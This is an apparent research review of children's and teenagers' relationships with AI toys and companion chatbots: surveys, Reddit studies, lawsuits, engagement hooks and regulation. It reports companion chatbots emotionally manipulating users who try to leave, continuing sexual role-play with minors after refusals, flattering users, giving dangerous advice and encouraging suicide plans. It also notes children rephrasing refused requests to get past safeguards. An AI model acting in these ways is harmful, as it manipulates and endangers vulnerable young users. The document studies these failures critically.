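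One reply is that the child is enjoying a fiction and doesn't believe it. Few people think *Sesame Street* wrongs children when Elmo tells them he loves them. According to Severson and Carlson, children understand from about age 4 that fictional characters aren't real. The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people treat robots like characters in a play, whose troubles move an audience that knows they aren't real. Neuroscience News describes research that makes a similar case about chatbot users in general, who can feel real affection for a character without moral qualms about resetting it.

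Not all children who attribute feelings or moral standing to a robot are pretending. Kahn and colleagues point out that children who met the robot Robovie mostly kept their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite a 2010 dissertation by Severson, who asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who said the dinosaur had social and moral qualities were not pretending, though children asked the same question about a stuffed dog were. Preschoolers may find it harder to tell pretence from belief. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) notes that they are still learning to separate real from pretend, and often don't know whether they saw something, imagined it or heard it from somebody.

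Pretend play is a stronger defence against the charge of deception when the child controls the pretence. A girl who makes her bear say that it is sad deceives nobody, because she knows she made up the sadness. Severson and Carlson observe that a robot comes with a built-in persona, which leaves the child less creative control. The defence therefore applies better to the talking toys that children designed at summer school than to Robovie, whose fear of the dark came from a script the children never saw.

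Another reply is that affection doesn't depend on the false belief that the toy has feelings. In the 2020 experiment in Amsterdam, children aged 8 and 9 who learned that a robot had no feelings did not feel significantly less close to it. If a child would love the toy anyway, the company may not have won her love by deceiving her. But the company then has less excuse for making false claims, because it could offer a lovable toy without them. In the later Amsterdam experiment, closeness did fall, which suggests that false claims may sometimes account for part of a child's affection.

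The premise that such deception always wrongs a child is also too strong. Severson and Carlson mention Santa Claus, whom children believe in largely because adults encourage them to, and few people think those adults wrong the children. The behaviour a false belief leads to seems to matter more than the falsehood itself. Unlike the Santa story, a toy that says "please don't put me in the closet" gives a child a reason to keep playing when she wanted to stop, and the company may benefit from that. The argument is most convincing for such pleas, especially when the child is too young to recognise them as part of a performance.

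### What an adult can truthfully say

The premise that the character has no feelings is easy to accept for Robovie or Nao, which spoke lines that people had written or selected, but it is more controversial for a toy that runs on a large language model. Business Standard reported in October 2026, in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, that the AI company Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Pilyoung Kim, who led the brain-imaging study, told Children and Screens in an interview that chatbots "cannot feel happy".

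A 4-year-old can follow a short answer like "It has no feelings", but an adult who says this takes a side in the dispute over whether AI characters have feelings. "Nobody knows" is more cautious, but the child might hear it as "it could be sad" and feel guilty about leaving the toy in a cupboard.

An adult can avoid both problems by separating the four beliefs. On any of these views, the toy isn't alive in the way a dog is, it doesn't get hungry, and a computer works out what it says. The toy's words are also poor evidence of what it feels, because the same model would tell the child that it never gets lonely if it were given different instructions. If a young child asks whether her toy misses her, a parent could answer, "People made it to say that. You can switch it off whenever you like."

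A 12-year-old can understand more, including that experts disagree about whether an AI could ever feel anything, and that a chatbot's output saying it has feelings doesn't settle the question. Nobody seems to have tested at what age children understand each of these explanations.

Adults also don't need to settle the question before asking a child to be gentle with a toy. Kahn and colleagues worry that children who can order a robot around, or mistreat it, may come to treat people the same way. Their study didn't test this, but a parent who shares the worry can object to cruelty without claiming that the toy is in pain. In Oh and colleagues' study, children aged 4 to 8 already had a simpler reason to treat an AI well, since they wanted it to keep working.

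## Comfort, reliance and harm among older children and teenagers

Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and nobody at school will hear what they say. Estimates of how many do so depend heavily on a survey's wording. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media found that 72% of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an "AI companion" at least once. But according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey's definition covered general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps like Character.AI and Replika.

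Questions about particular uses give lower figures. In *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026), Silberling reports a Pew Research Center finding that 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media found a higher figure in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 conducted in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about a third of all the children surveyed.

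Most young people with an AI companion also have friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes a report on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, of whom 33% had an AI companion and 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. At least 26% must therefore have had both.

### What young people get from it

Chatbots and robots may make it easier for children to talk about their problems. Firmino and Vosloo mention a study in which children told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult, but do not give the children's ages or the size of the study. In The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, many young people who used AI while struggling said it was easier than talking to people they knew and let them avoid burdening anyone. They also reported more obstacles to professional care,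 such as cost or a lack of support from their caregivers.

According to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Most found the advice helpful, but nearly two-thirds had told nobody they used chatbots this way. A 13-year-old who might otherwise have said nothing gains something by telling a chatbot. But if she would otherwise have told her mother, she may lose the help of someone who could call a doctor or talk to her school.

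Chatbots seem to relieve distress for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, mainly with adults, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. The Jed Foundation reports that young people often felt better after using AI, but that this did not consistently lead to good experiences over time.

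Reassurance may wear off especially quickly. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Presumably the first answer did not settle his nerves.

Teenagers also use chatbots to rehearse social situations. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had practised conversations or social skills with AI. One Reddit user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues, probably a teenager, practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat because it was less awkward than trying them with a person, and came to realise that their assigned gender did not fit. These accounts show that rehearsal can help somebody take a difficult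 step, but not that it improves social skills, and a chatbot that responds warmly to everything is poor preparation for rejection.

### What the Reddit posts describe

Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed these posts in the same Drexel University study in which they identified contingent communication, relational continuity and perceived subjectivity. They began with 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords to find posts about attachment and overuse. They then used a language model to identify which posts were probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents and exams.

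The same model picked out passages, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. Software grouped the quotations by meaning, setting aside about 38% that fitted no group. Two researchers then read through the groups, settled on 53 topics and arranged them into seven themes:

| Theme | Posts | Quotations |
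|---|---|---|
| A source of support that is always available | 1,553 | 2,561 |
| Why adolescents may be especially vulnerable, and how they react to restrictions | 401 | 667 |
| Effects of role-play on identity, memory and emotions | 664 | 929 |
| Characters that turn romantic, sexual or stereotyped | 801 | 1,083 |
| Effects of dependence on relationships and well-being | 844 | 1,154 |
| Guilt, stigma and trouble with schoolwork | 1,730 | 3,068 |
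| Company decisions that affect attached users | 584 | 816 |

One post can count towards several themes. The largest theme concerns the harms of dependence, but this doesn't mean that most teenagers who use companion chatbots experience those harms. The keywords favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and the researchers told the model to look for passages about dependence and loneliness, so contented users were unlikely to appear.

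Nobody verified the ages of the people who wrote the posts. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, and it found 74% of all the teenage posts. But whoever supplied the labels for this check presumably had only the text to go by, so both that person and the model could have mistaken a 19-year-old who complained about exams and parents for someone younger.

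The posts are most useful for revealing experiences that survey designers might not think to ask about. One user sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Others noticed their personalities becoming more like those of the characters they played. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful, since adolescents have always tried out different identities, but one user was uncomfortable with how much they had come to resemble their characters.

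Several users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the character was artificial, including one who saw an offline relationship as a possible betrayal. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. A third considered a character dead after an update, and a fourth had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

De Freitas suggests that the guilt comes from people's urges to seek comfort when they are upset and to give it when someone else seems upset. A companion chatbot can provoke both, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. The evidence for this account comes mostly from adults, but it would explain why a teenager who is sure that a character has no feelings can still find it hard to ignore a plea not to go.

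### Lost sleep, schoolwork and friends

The group's other study, by Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, is smaller but has better evidence of age, because its 318 posts came from users who said they were 13 to 17. The posts appeared on Reddit's main Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025. More of these teenagers mentioned starting to use the chatbot for emotional reasons than for fun. They gave coping as a reason in 12.3% of posts and loneliness in 7.6%, compared with 3.1% for creative projects and 2.5% for entertainment.

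The most common complaint, found in 18.9% of posts, was teenagers' frustration with their own use. In 12.6%, they said they put Character.AI before everything else, in 7.6% they described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, and in 5% they said they had given up hobbies. One had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction. Another had skipped classes to chat, and a third reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or almost 13 hours a day. In 4.7% of posts, teenagers described quitting and then returning, often when they felt low.

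These percentages are based only on what people mentioned in their posts. The true figures for this group could be higher, because a teenager who wrote about losing sleep may also have tried to quit without mentioning it. The figures for teenagers in general are probably much lower, since the researchers searched for posts about overuse.

The posts also describe how some teenagers stopped using chatbots or cut down their use. In 12.6% of posts, they had realised that the chatbot was affecting their lives more than they intended. In 5.7%, they used it less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other things to do. One teenager lost interest in romantic role-play after getting a boyfriend.

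Representative surveys provide less evidence about this kind of dependence. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 20% of AI users aged 9 to 17 said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without AI for a month, as did 42% of daily users. But the question covered every kind of AI, and 85% of these children used it for schoolwork, so some who expected difficulty may rely on AI for schoolwork without being attached to a character.

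### Unwanted sex and dangerous advice

Of the 823 chatbot users in the same survey, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult the last time it happened. The question doesn't distinguish sexual content from other kinds, such as violence or swearing.

The Reddit posts are more specific. One user set up a character as a parent, but it kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted touching of their character. A third told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would carry on. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that such exchanges could teach teenagers that refusals are negotiable. Nobody seems to know whether teenagers carry this lesson into their own relationships, but even if they don't,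 there was no good reason for the chatbots to continue.

Firmino found similar behaviour in research on more than 100 companion apps, 11 of which she examined in depth. When she told the chatbots she was a child, most gave responses that raised serious safety concerns, and some began explicit sexual conversations immediately. Only one had strong protections. It asked her age, adjusted its replies and urged her to report harmful behaviour. She described these tests in July 2025, so the apps may have changed since.

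Some teenagers look for sexual role-play. WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship* reports that the researcher Eva Telzer found in focus groups that one of the apps teenagers used most was SpicyChat AI, which is intended for adults. A filter that stops a fictional parent from making sexual advances won't do much for a 15-year-old who deliberately visits an adult site.

Companion chatbots can also give dangerous advice. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* mentions one that gave a recipe for napalm, and Firmino and Vosloo cite reports of others encouraging violence against parents or dismissing a teenager's suicidal thoughts. These cases don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

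### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious claims concern teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died after extensive, sometimes intimate and sexually explicit conversations with Character.AI chatbots, according to Futurism. Two lawsuits against Character.AI and Google, one over his death, allege that Character.AI released a reckless and negligent product that emotionally and sexually abused several minors.

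Quartz reports that the parents of another teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their child before the child's suicide. OpenAI then said it would add parental controls. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) describes a Senate hearing where parents testified that chatbots had encouraged two teenagers' suicide plans.

The deaths are facts, and saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote. Whether the chatbot caused a death and whether the company was legally at fault are separate questions. A complaint gives one side's account. A judge who allows a case to proceed has normally decided only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. A settlement usually ends a case without any finding about cause. A company does not admit fault by adding parental controls or by restricting minors' chats, as Character.AI began to do in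 November 2025.

Even at trial, it would be hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to one death, because a teenager in despair may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that put their life at risk. But De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app, which is officially limited to adults, had helped prevent them from killing themselves. One teenager in the Character.AI posts had left school at 15 and seen no reason to keep going, but said that everything changed after finding the site. These are users' own judgements, and nobody can check what would have happened without the chatbots.

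A chatbot that comforts thousands of users can still fail the one who is in the most danger. A company therefore doesn't need to know its chatbot's average effect to see that the chatbot should never encourage a suicide plan.

### Does loneliness come first?

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less often or never. Lonely children may turn to AI for company, or using AI may reduce the time they spend with other people. Both could happen to the same child, each making the other worse.

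The survey can't separate these explanations. Age could also explain part of the pattern if teenagers are lonelier than 9- to 12-year-olds, because they were more likely to use AI daily (29% compared with 17%). The survey also counted search summaries as AI. These were the most widely used kind, and reading them probably doesn't make children lonely.

The Jed Foundation surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when in emotional distress reported poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data can't show which came first. The comparison is also partly circular, because only students who had been in distress could be in the group that used AI for it. A fairer study would compare equally distressed students who did and did not turn to AI.

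Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that struggling children seek out AI and that using it may make their difficulties worse. Earlier in the year, Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported that she had called for studies that follow children over time and combine records of their behavior with their own accounts of it.

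*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for part of the link. The order of events makes this better evidence than a single survey, but 63% of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Friendships that were already fading might also have led users both to keep using the chatbot and to see other people less. The study covered the platform's users in general, so its result may not hold for 13-year-olds.

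*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by chatbots in the second of three surveys were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A stricter analysis, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, failed to produce a usable result. The students who felt supported may therefore have differed from the others from the start.

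*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games, so lonely people were unlikely to end up mostly in one group. De Freitas notes that the two studies with the strongest evidence so far of harm to social life, a four-week trial and a 12-month study, lacked a comparison group that used no AI.

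Other trials in De Freitas's review compare chatbots with people or with no help. College students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks reported better well-being than students who weren't given it. In another study, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. The participants with a human partner had first met that person face to face, which may have helped the friendship form.

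None of these results can replace a trial with minors. An adult who uses a chatbot may already have a partner and long-standing friends, whereas a 14-year-old is still learning how to form such relationships. It would be hard to justify a trial that gave companion chatbots to lonely 14-year-olds who had never used one. A more acceptable trial could recruit teenagers who already use them, ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for a month, and measure sleep, time with friends and loneliness in both groups.

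### Who seems most at risk

Lonely children, and those who find it hard to make friends, are more likely to discuss their feelings with AI. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 48% of AI users who had trouble making friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who had no trouble. GeekWire reports that a third of child users said chatting with a bot felt like talking to a friend, rising to half among vulnerable children. One in eight said they talked to a chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to, rising to nearly one in four among vulnerable children.

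Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites research finding that about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed them with generative AI, and that those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to do so. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adolescents aged 11 to 15 who preferred a chatbot that said it cared about them were more anxious than those who preferred a plainer one.

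These findings agree on who turns to chatbots for support, but they don't establish who comes to harm. Lonely teenagers may benefit most from an evening's conversation but also be most at risk if they keep returning for a year. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and greater well-being was strongest among the loneliest. It also cites research linking intensive use to lower well-being among people with little human support.

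The evidence that some teenagers are more likely than others to be harmed is so far suggestive at best. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, treats dependence and the displacement of other people as documented in some groups of users, but finds that nobody has yet measured how much of either the chatbots cause across a whole population. A parent or teacher can already ask a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot whether there is also a person she could tell.

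## Design choices that raise or lower dependence

Features that make a chatbot harder to leave or easier to return to are often called engagement hooks. For example, when a teenager says goodnight, a companion chatbot can give her a reason to stay. Companies have a motive to include hooks because their income from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases grows with use. Researchers have tested only one hook in experiments, all with adults. Most of the evidence for the others comes from adults who tried out products and recorded what happened. These tests can show that a hook exists, but not how it affects children.

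### Pleas at the moment of goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which signals to the software that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data. Users were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

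Researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye by having a language model play the user. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each app and classified the replies by hand. On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies used emotional manipulation, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the character, or described the character physically holding the user back.

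The sixth app, Flourish, never pleaded with users to stay. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour. That is plausible, but their audit can't show that anyone at the other companies planned the pleas. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and a language model playing a devoted girlfriend may beg the user to stay because characters in romantic fiction do.

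The next study tested whether the pleas work. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,178 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, and analysed the results for the 1,161 who passed a comprehension check. Their average age was 42. When the 15 minutes were up, each participant had to send a farewell, and Jessie gave one of six replies. After that, they could leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes:

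| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play, and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
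| Says it has "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. The reply that promised one more thing worked mainly by making people curious. Several of the others made people angry, and they wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too".

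The experiment told participants to say goodbye, so they hadn't chosen to leave. The plain goodbye also gave them nothing to answer, whereas most of the other replies asked a question or left something unsaid. A friendly question about tomorrow might also have kept people for a while, without emotional pressure.

An extra minute of chat also falls far short of dependence. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made adults more inclined to stop using the app, so a tactic that prolongs one conversation may still reduce use over time. Children might react differently, but nobody seems to have run the experiment with them. A 5-year-old whose parents have taught her to answer when someone speaks to her may find it harder to walk away, and she may not recognise the plea as a tactic. Guilt may also take more than 15 minutes to develop. The Reddit user whose character acted upset about absences,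 probably a teenager, had presumably been chatting with it for longer.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four AI toys for the consumer group PIRG and found that two at times discouraged the adult testers from leaving. Companies market toys of this kind for ages 3 to 12. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) describe a more extreme case, in which a chatbot threatened to harm itself when a young user tried to leave.

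### Other hooks

**Constant availability.** A friend is sometimes asleep, busy or cross, so a child who wants company has to wait or find somebody else. With an AI toy, the child doesn't have to wait. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), adults tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it answered, "Of course." A teddy bear is also there all night, but it can't hold a conversation. No study has compared children who can talk to a toy at any hour with children whose toy stops responding at bedtime.

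**Agreement and praise.** A tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked talking to her as much as she liked talking to it, and it replied, "Not as much as I like you." Part of the cause is that companies train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which Saha and colleagues point out can teach the models to agree when they should object. Some experts in the studies they reviewed worried that a companion that always agrees gives young people less practice in handling disagreement and making up afterwards. Others worried that autistic adolescents might come to expect people to be as patient as the companion. These are reasonable predictions, but nobody has tested them over time. The harm to learning is easier to show, because a character that praises every answer can't correct a wrong one.

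**Unprompted messages.** When a tester using an account for a 6-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages. Messages like these can start a conversation the child wasn't thinking of having. Teaching characters also prompt a silent child, and a preschooler may need the extra time and a reminder to answer a question. But she is still taking part in that conversation, whereas a toy that calls out after she has gone to play with her brother is competing with him for her attention.

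**Rewards for use.** Common Sense Media found virtual coins, gems and bonuses in some toys. Such rewards are already common in apps for young children, according to research cited in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*. A daily reward gives a child a reason to return even if she has lost interest in the character, so frequent use becomes weaker evidence of a bond. The toy tests did not compare children who received rewards with children who didn't.

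**Payment to keep a bond.** Some toys allow 30 free hours a month, or about an hour a day, and then charge for more. Daily Voice reports that the chatbot in Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as 3, costs $4.99 a month. A parent who cancels may have to explain to a 4-year-old why her friend has stopped talking. Limiting use to an hour a day might do some children good, but this limit takes effect when the allowance runs out, perhaps in the middle of a story, and the company lifts it for a fee. How children react to the cutoff is unknown.

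Common Sense Media concludes that these toys create emotional attachment by design and can lead to dependence. The tests support the claim about design better than the claim about dependence, because no children took part. The testers rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children, whereas only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media infers that the true rate is much higher than parents report, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of replies, many of them to deliberately difficult questions, and the second is a share of parents.

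In the organisation's poll of parents, 22% wanted an AI toy to be a companion for their child, and 56% did not.

### Endings, backstories and teaching roles

The simplest alternative to a plea is a natural stopping point. For example, when a bedtime story ends, the character can say goodnight without suggesting another. Jessie's plain goodbye gives this some indirect support, as most adults who heard it left almost at once. A toy for young children first has to recognise that they want to stop. "Go to bed" was not a clear enough signal for the Curio toys that children aged 6 to 11 tried in Washington.

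A forced stop may work less well than a natural one. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may send users to other services. This seems more likely for a 15-year-old with a phone than for a preschooler whose only AI character is a talking bear.

Some researchers also propose limiting a character's backstory, so that it doesn't invent a childhood, a family or personal troubles for the user to care about. This may have less effect than supporters hope, since children aged 7 to 10 at the Amsterdam museum did not feel closer to the robot Nao when it told them secrets. A backstory may even be useful. Tega's story about its poor hearing helped children aged 3 to 8 learn vocabulary when the robot also adapted its speech. However, neither experiment tested a character that tells a child new secrets every night for months.

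A narrow teaching role has better evidence behind it. The designer can write the questions in advance and use a language model only to judge whether the child's answer is clear and relevant, a restriction that appears in Saha and colleagues' review. Elinor, the television rabbit, worked in a similar way with older software. Talking with her helped children aged 4 to 6 learn without increasing their attachment to her after one episode, though a whole series might have a different effect. However, a character limited to fixed questions can't follow a child who wants to change the subject.

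Even a character that only teaches can make a child dependent on its help. Teachers try to prevent this through scaffolding, giving a child just enough support to do what she can almost do alone, then withdrawing it as she improves. A chatbot can offer a hint before an answer or leave part of the work for the child. But withholding the answer isn't always enough. In one study reviewed by Saha and colleagues, step-by-step help with writing made weaker students rely on the AI more, because the long feedback gave them extra work in a short lesson. None of the systems in the review had been tested to see whether students came to rely on them less over time.

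### Bringing other people in

A character can also encourage a child to take problems to an adult. If a 6-year-old says that somebody at school hit her, a toy might say it is sorry that happened and ask which grown-up she could tell, so that she doesn't confide only in the toy.

Current products do this unreliably. In simulated crises involving teenagers, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and referred the user to support in only 10%, according to research that Saha and colleagues cite. When a tester using an account for an 8-year-old made statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for a parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. Miko 3 told another tester, also using an account for an 8-year-old, that places to jump from included "your roof, or a window".

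Children, parents and experts in several of the reviewed studies worried that sending parents everything a child confides would feel like surveillance and make children less willing to talk. One proposal is that the chatbot ask the child's permission before passing something on. Children thought, however, that it should pass on anything involving immediate danger. A toy could encourage the child to tell an adult about ordinary troubles and alert an adult itself in an emergency, if it can tell the two apart.

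Parents can also join the conversation. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, 10 American parents of children aged 4 to 15 imagined that AI might help them take part in family play. They also worried that their children would become attached to it and spend less time with people. They saw abilities such as playing a character and adapting to the child as both useful and worrying.

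Parents who join in may strengthen their child's bond with the character, since parents' encouragement was associated with stronger bonds in Bond and Calvert's survey about children aged 8 and under. A stronger bond need not mean more dependence. A girl who plays with a talking bear and her father may love the bear more than a girl who plays with it alone, but the bear isn't taking her father's place. If a study measured only closeness, his involvement would look as if it had made her more dependent.

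### Memory that a family can inspect and delete

Designers could store a character's memory as a list that the family can read, correct and erase. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which the user chooses the settings, from personalisation, in which the robot infers what the user wants. An editable memory would move a toy towards customisation. It would also give parents more work, since a 4-year-old would need them to manage the list.

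Common Sense Media found that Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, while Miko 3 does not. Some transcripts left out words without explanation, and deletion was often incomplete or impossible. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% of parents wanted a toy to save no data, and another 27% were comfortable with a toy saving data if they could view and delete it.

These controls over what a toy remembers protect privacy, but their effect on the bond is unknown. Among Dutch children aged 8 to 10, a robot's memory slowed the decline in closeness, so deleting memories might let a bond fade sooner. Yet a child who chooses what her toy remembers could become fonder of it. An experiment could test this by giving every child the same toy with the same memory and letting only half of them edit it.

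### When one feature both teaches and binds

Some features that help children learn may also strengthen the bond, so designers can't simply remove everything that makes a character appealing. A reply that fits a child's answer corrects her mistake and also makes her feel that somebody is listening. Questions helped children aged 3 to 6 understand a story, but they also raised trust in a robot among children aged 7 to 10. Memory lets a tutor return to last week's difficulty, but it also lets a toy remind the child how much they have shared.

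The designer can still choose what each feature is for. A tutor could remember that a child confuses 6 times 7 with 6 times 8 without remembering that she was lonely on Tuesday. It could reply to her sum in detail and to her goodbye in three words. The table sets out what the evidence supports for each choice:

| Design choice | Effect on closeness or dependence | Effect on learning | Strength of evidence |
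|---|---|---|---|
| Pleas or teasers at goodbye | Adults stayed 26 to 82 seconds longer; dependence unknown | Unknown | Good for adults' time in one chat; none for children |
| Constant availability | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: adults' tests of toys |
| Agreement and praise | Unknown | Generic responses taught less than fitting ones at ages 4 to 7 | Weak for the bond; moderate for learning |
| Unprompted messages | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: adults' tests of one toy |
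| Rewards for use | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: adults' tests of toys |
| Payment to continue | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: adults' tests of toys |
| Natural stopping points | Most adults left soon after a plain goodbye | Unknown | Indirect |
| Limited backstory | Confiding did not raise closeness at ages 7 to 10 | May remove some help with vocabulary at ages 3 to 8 | Moderate for one meeting; none for longer use |
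| Narrow teaching role | No added attachment after one episode at ages 4 to 6 | Gains at ages 4 to 7 | Weak for the bond; good for learning |
| Questions and hints that leave the work to the child | Effect on later reliance unknown | Questions with fitting replies help at ages 3 to 7 | Good for questions; weak for withdrawing help |
| Directing problems to an adult | Unknown | Unknown | Proposals only |
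| Parents taking part | Stronger bonds with television characters at age 8 and under; dependence unknown | Parents' questions and corrections help preschoolers learn words | One survey for the bond; an experiment for learning |
| Memory the family can inspect and delete | Unknown | Unknown | Proposals only |

### The October 2026 review

Saha and colleagues looked systematically for tested protections. From 750 records, they selected 100 studies of AI and people under 18, published between 2019 and 2026. They linked each risk in those studies to any measures meant to reduce it and noted how far each measure had progressed.

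Of 52 measures, 24 were only proposals, one had reached the design stage, 14 were in working systems and 13 had been evaluated. The evaluations often checked only whether the software performed its task accurately, not whether children were safer. Suggestions for companion chatbots included limited backstories, natural stopping points and encouragement to reconnect with people offline. No study had tested any of these long enough to show whether it reduces emotional attachment or dependence.

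Saha and colleagues also found no study that tested a safeguard after young people had had time to find a way round it. Children in several of the studies got round safeguards, for example by rephrasing a request that the chatbot had refused.

The search covered English-language computing conferences and journals, so it missed much of developmental psychology, including most of the work on children and robots. That work has tested transparency and memory, but it measured closeness rather than dependence, usually after a single meeting, so the wider literature doesn't show whether these features affect dependence either. An unproven safeguard may still work, and some, like a plain goodbye, are so easy to add that a company has no good reason to wait for a trial.

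### Rules on relational design

Lawmakers have begun to regulate these design choices. Under California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, a companion chatbot operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI. By default, the operator must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

The closest evidence on reminders comes from the Amsterdam transparency experiments with children aged 8 to 10, which had mixed results for closeness and did not test reminders over weeks of use. The three-hour reminder interval would also miss a lot of use. A child who spread 30 free hours evenly over a month would never reach it, though a teenager who chats all weekend would. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision. The signed law doesn't forbid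 chatbots from pleading with a child who is leaving.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for public comment. The draft would require companies offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and let users delete their chat history. The final wording may differ. The provision on leaving has the best experimental support of these, although the experiments involved American adults.

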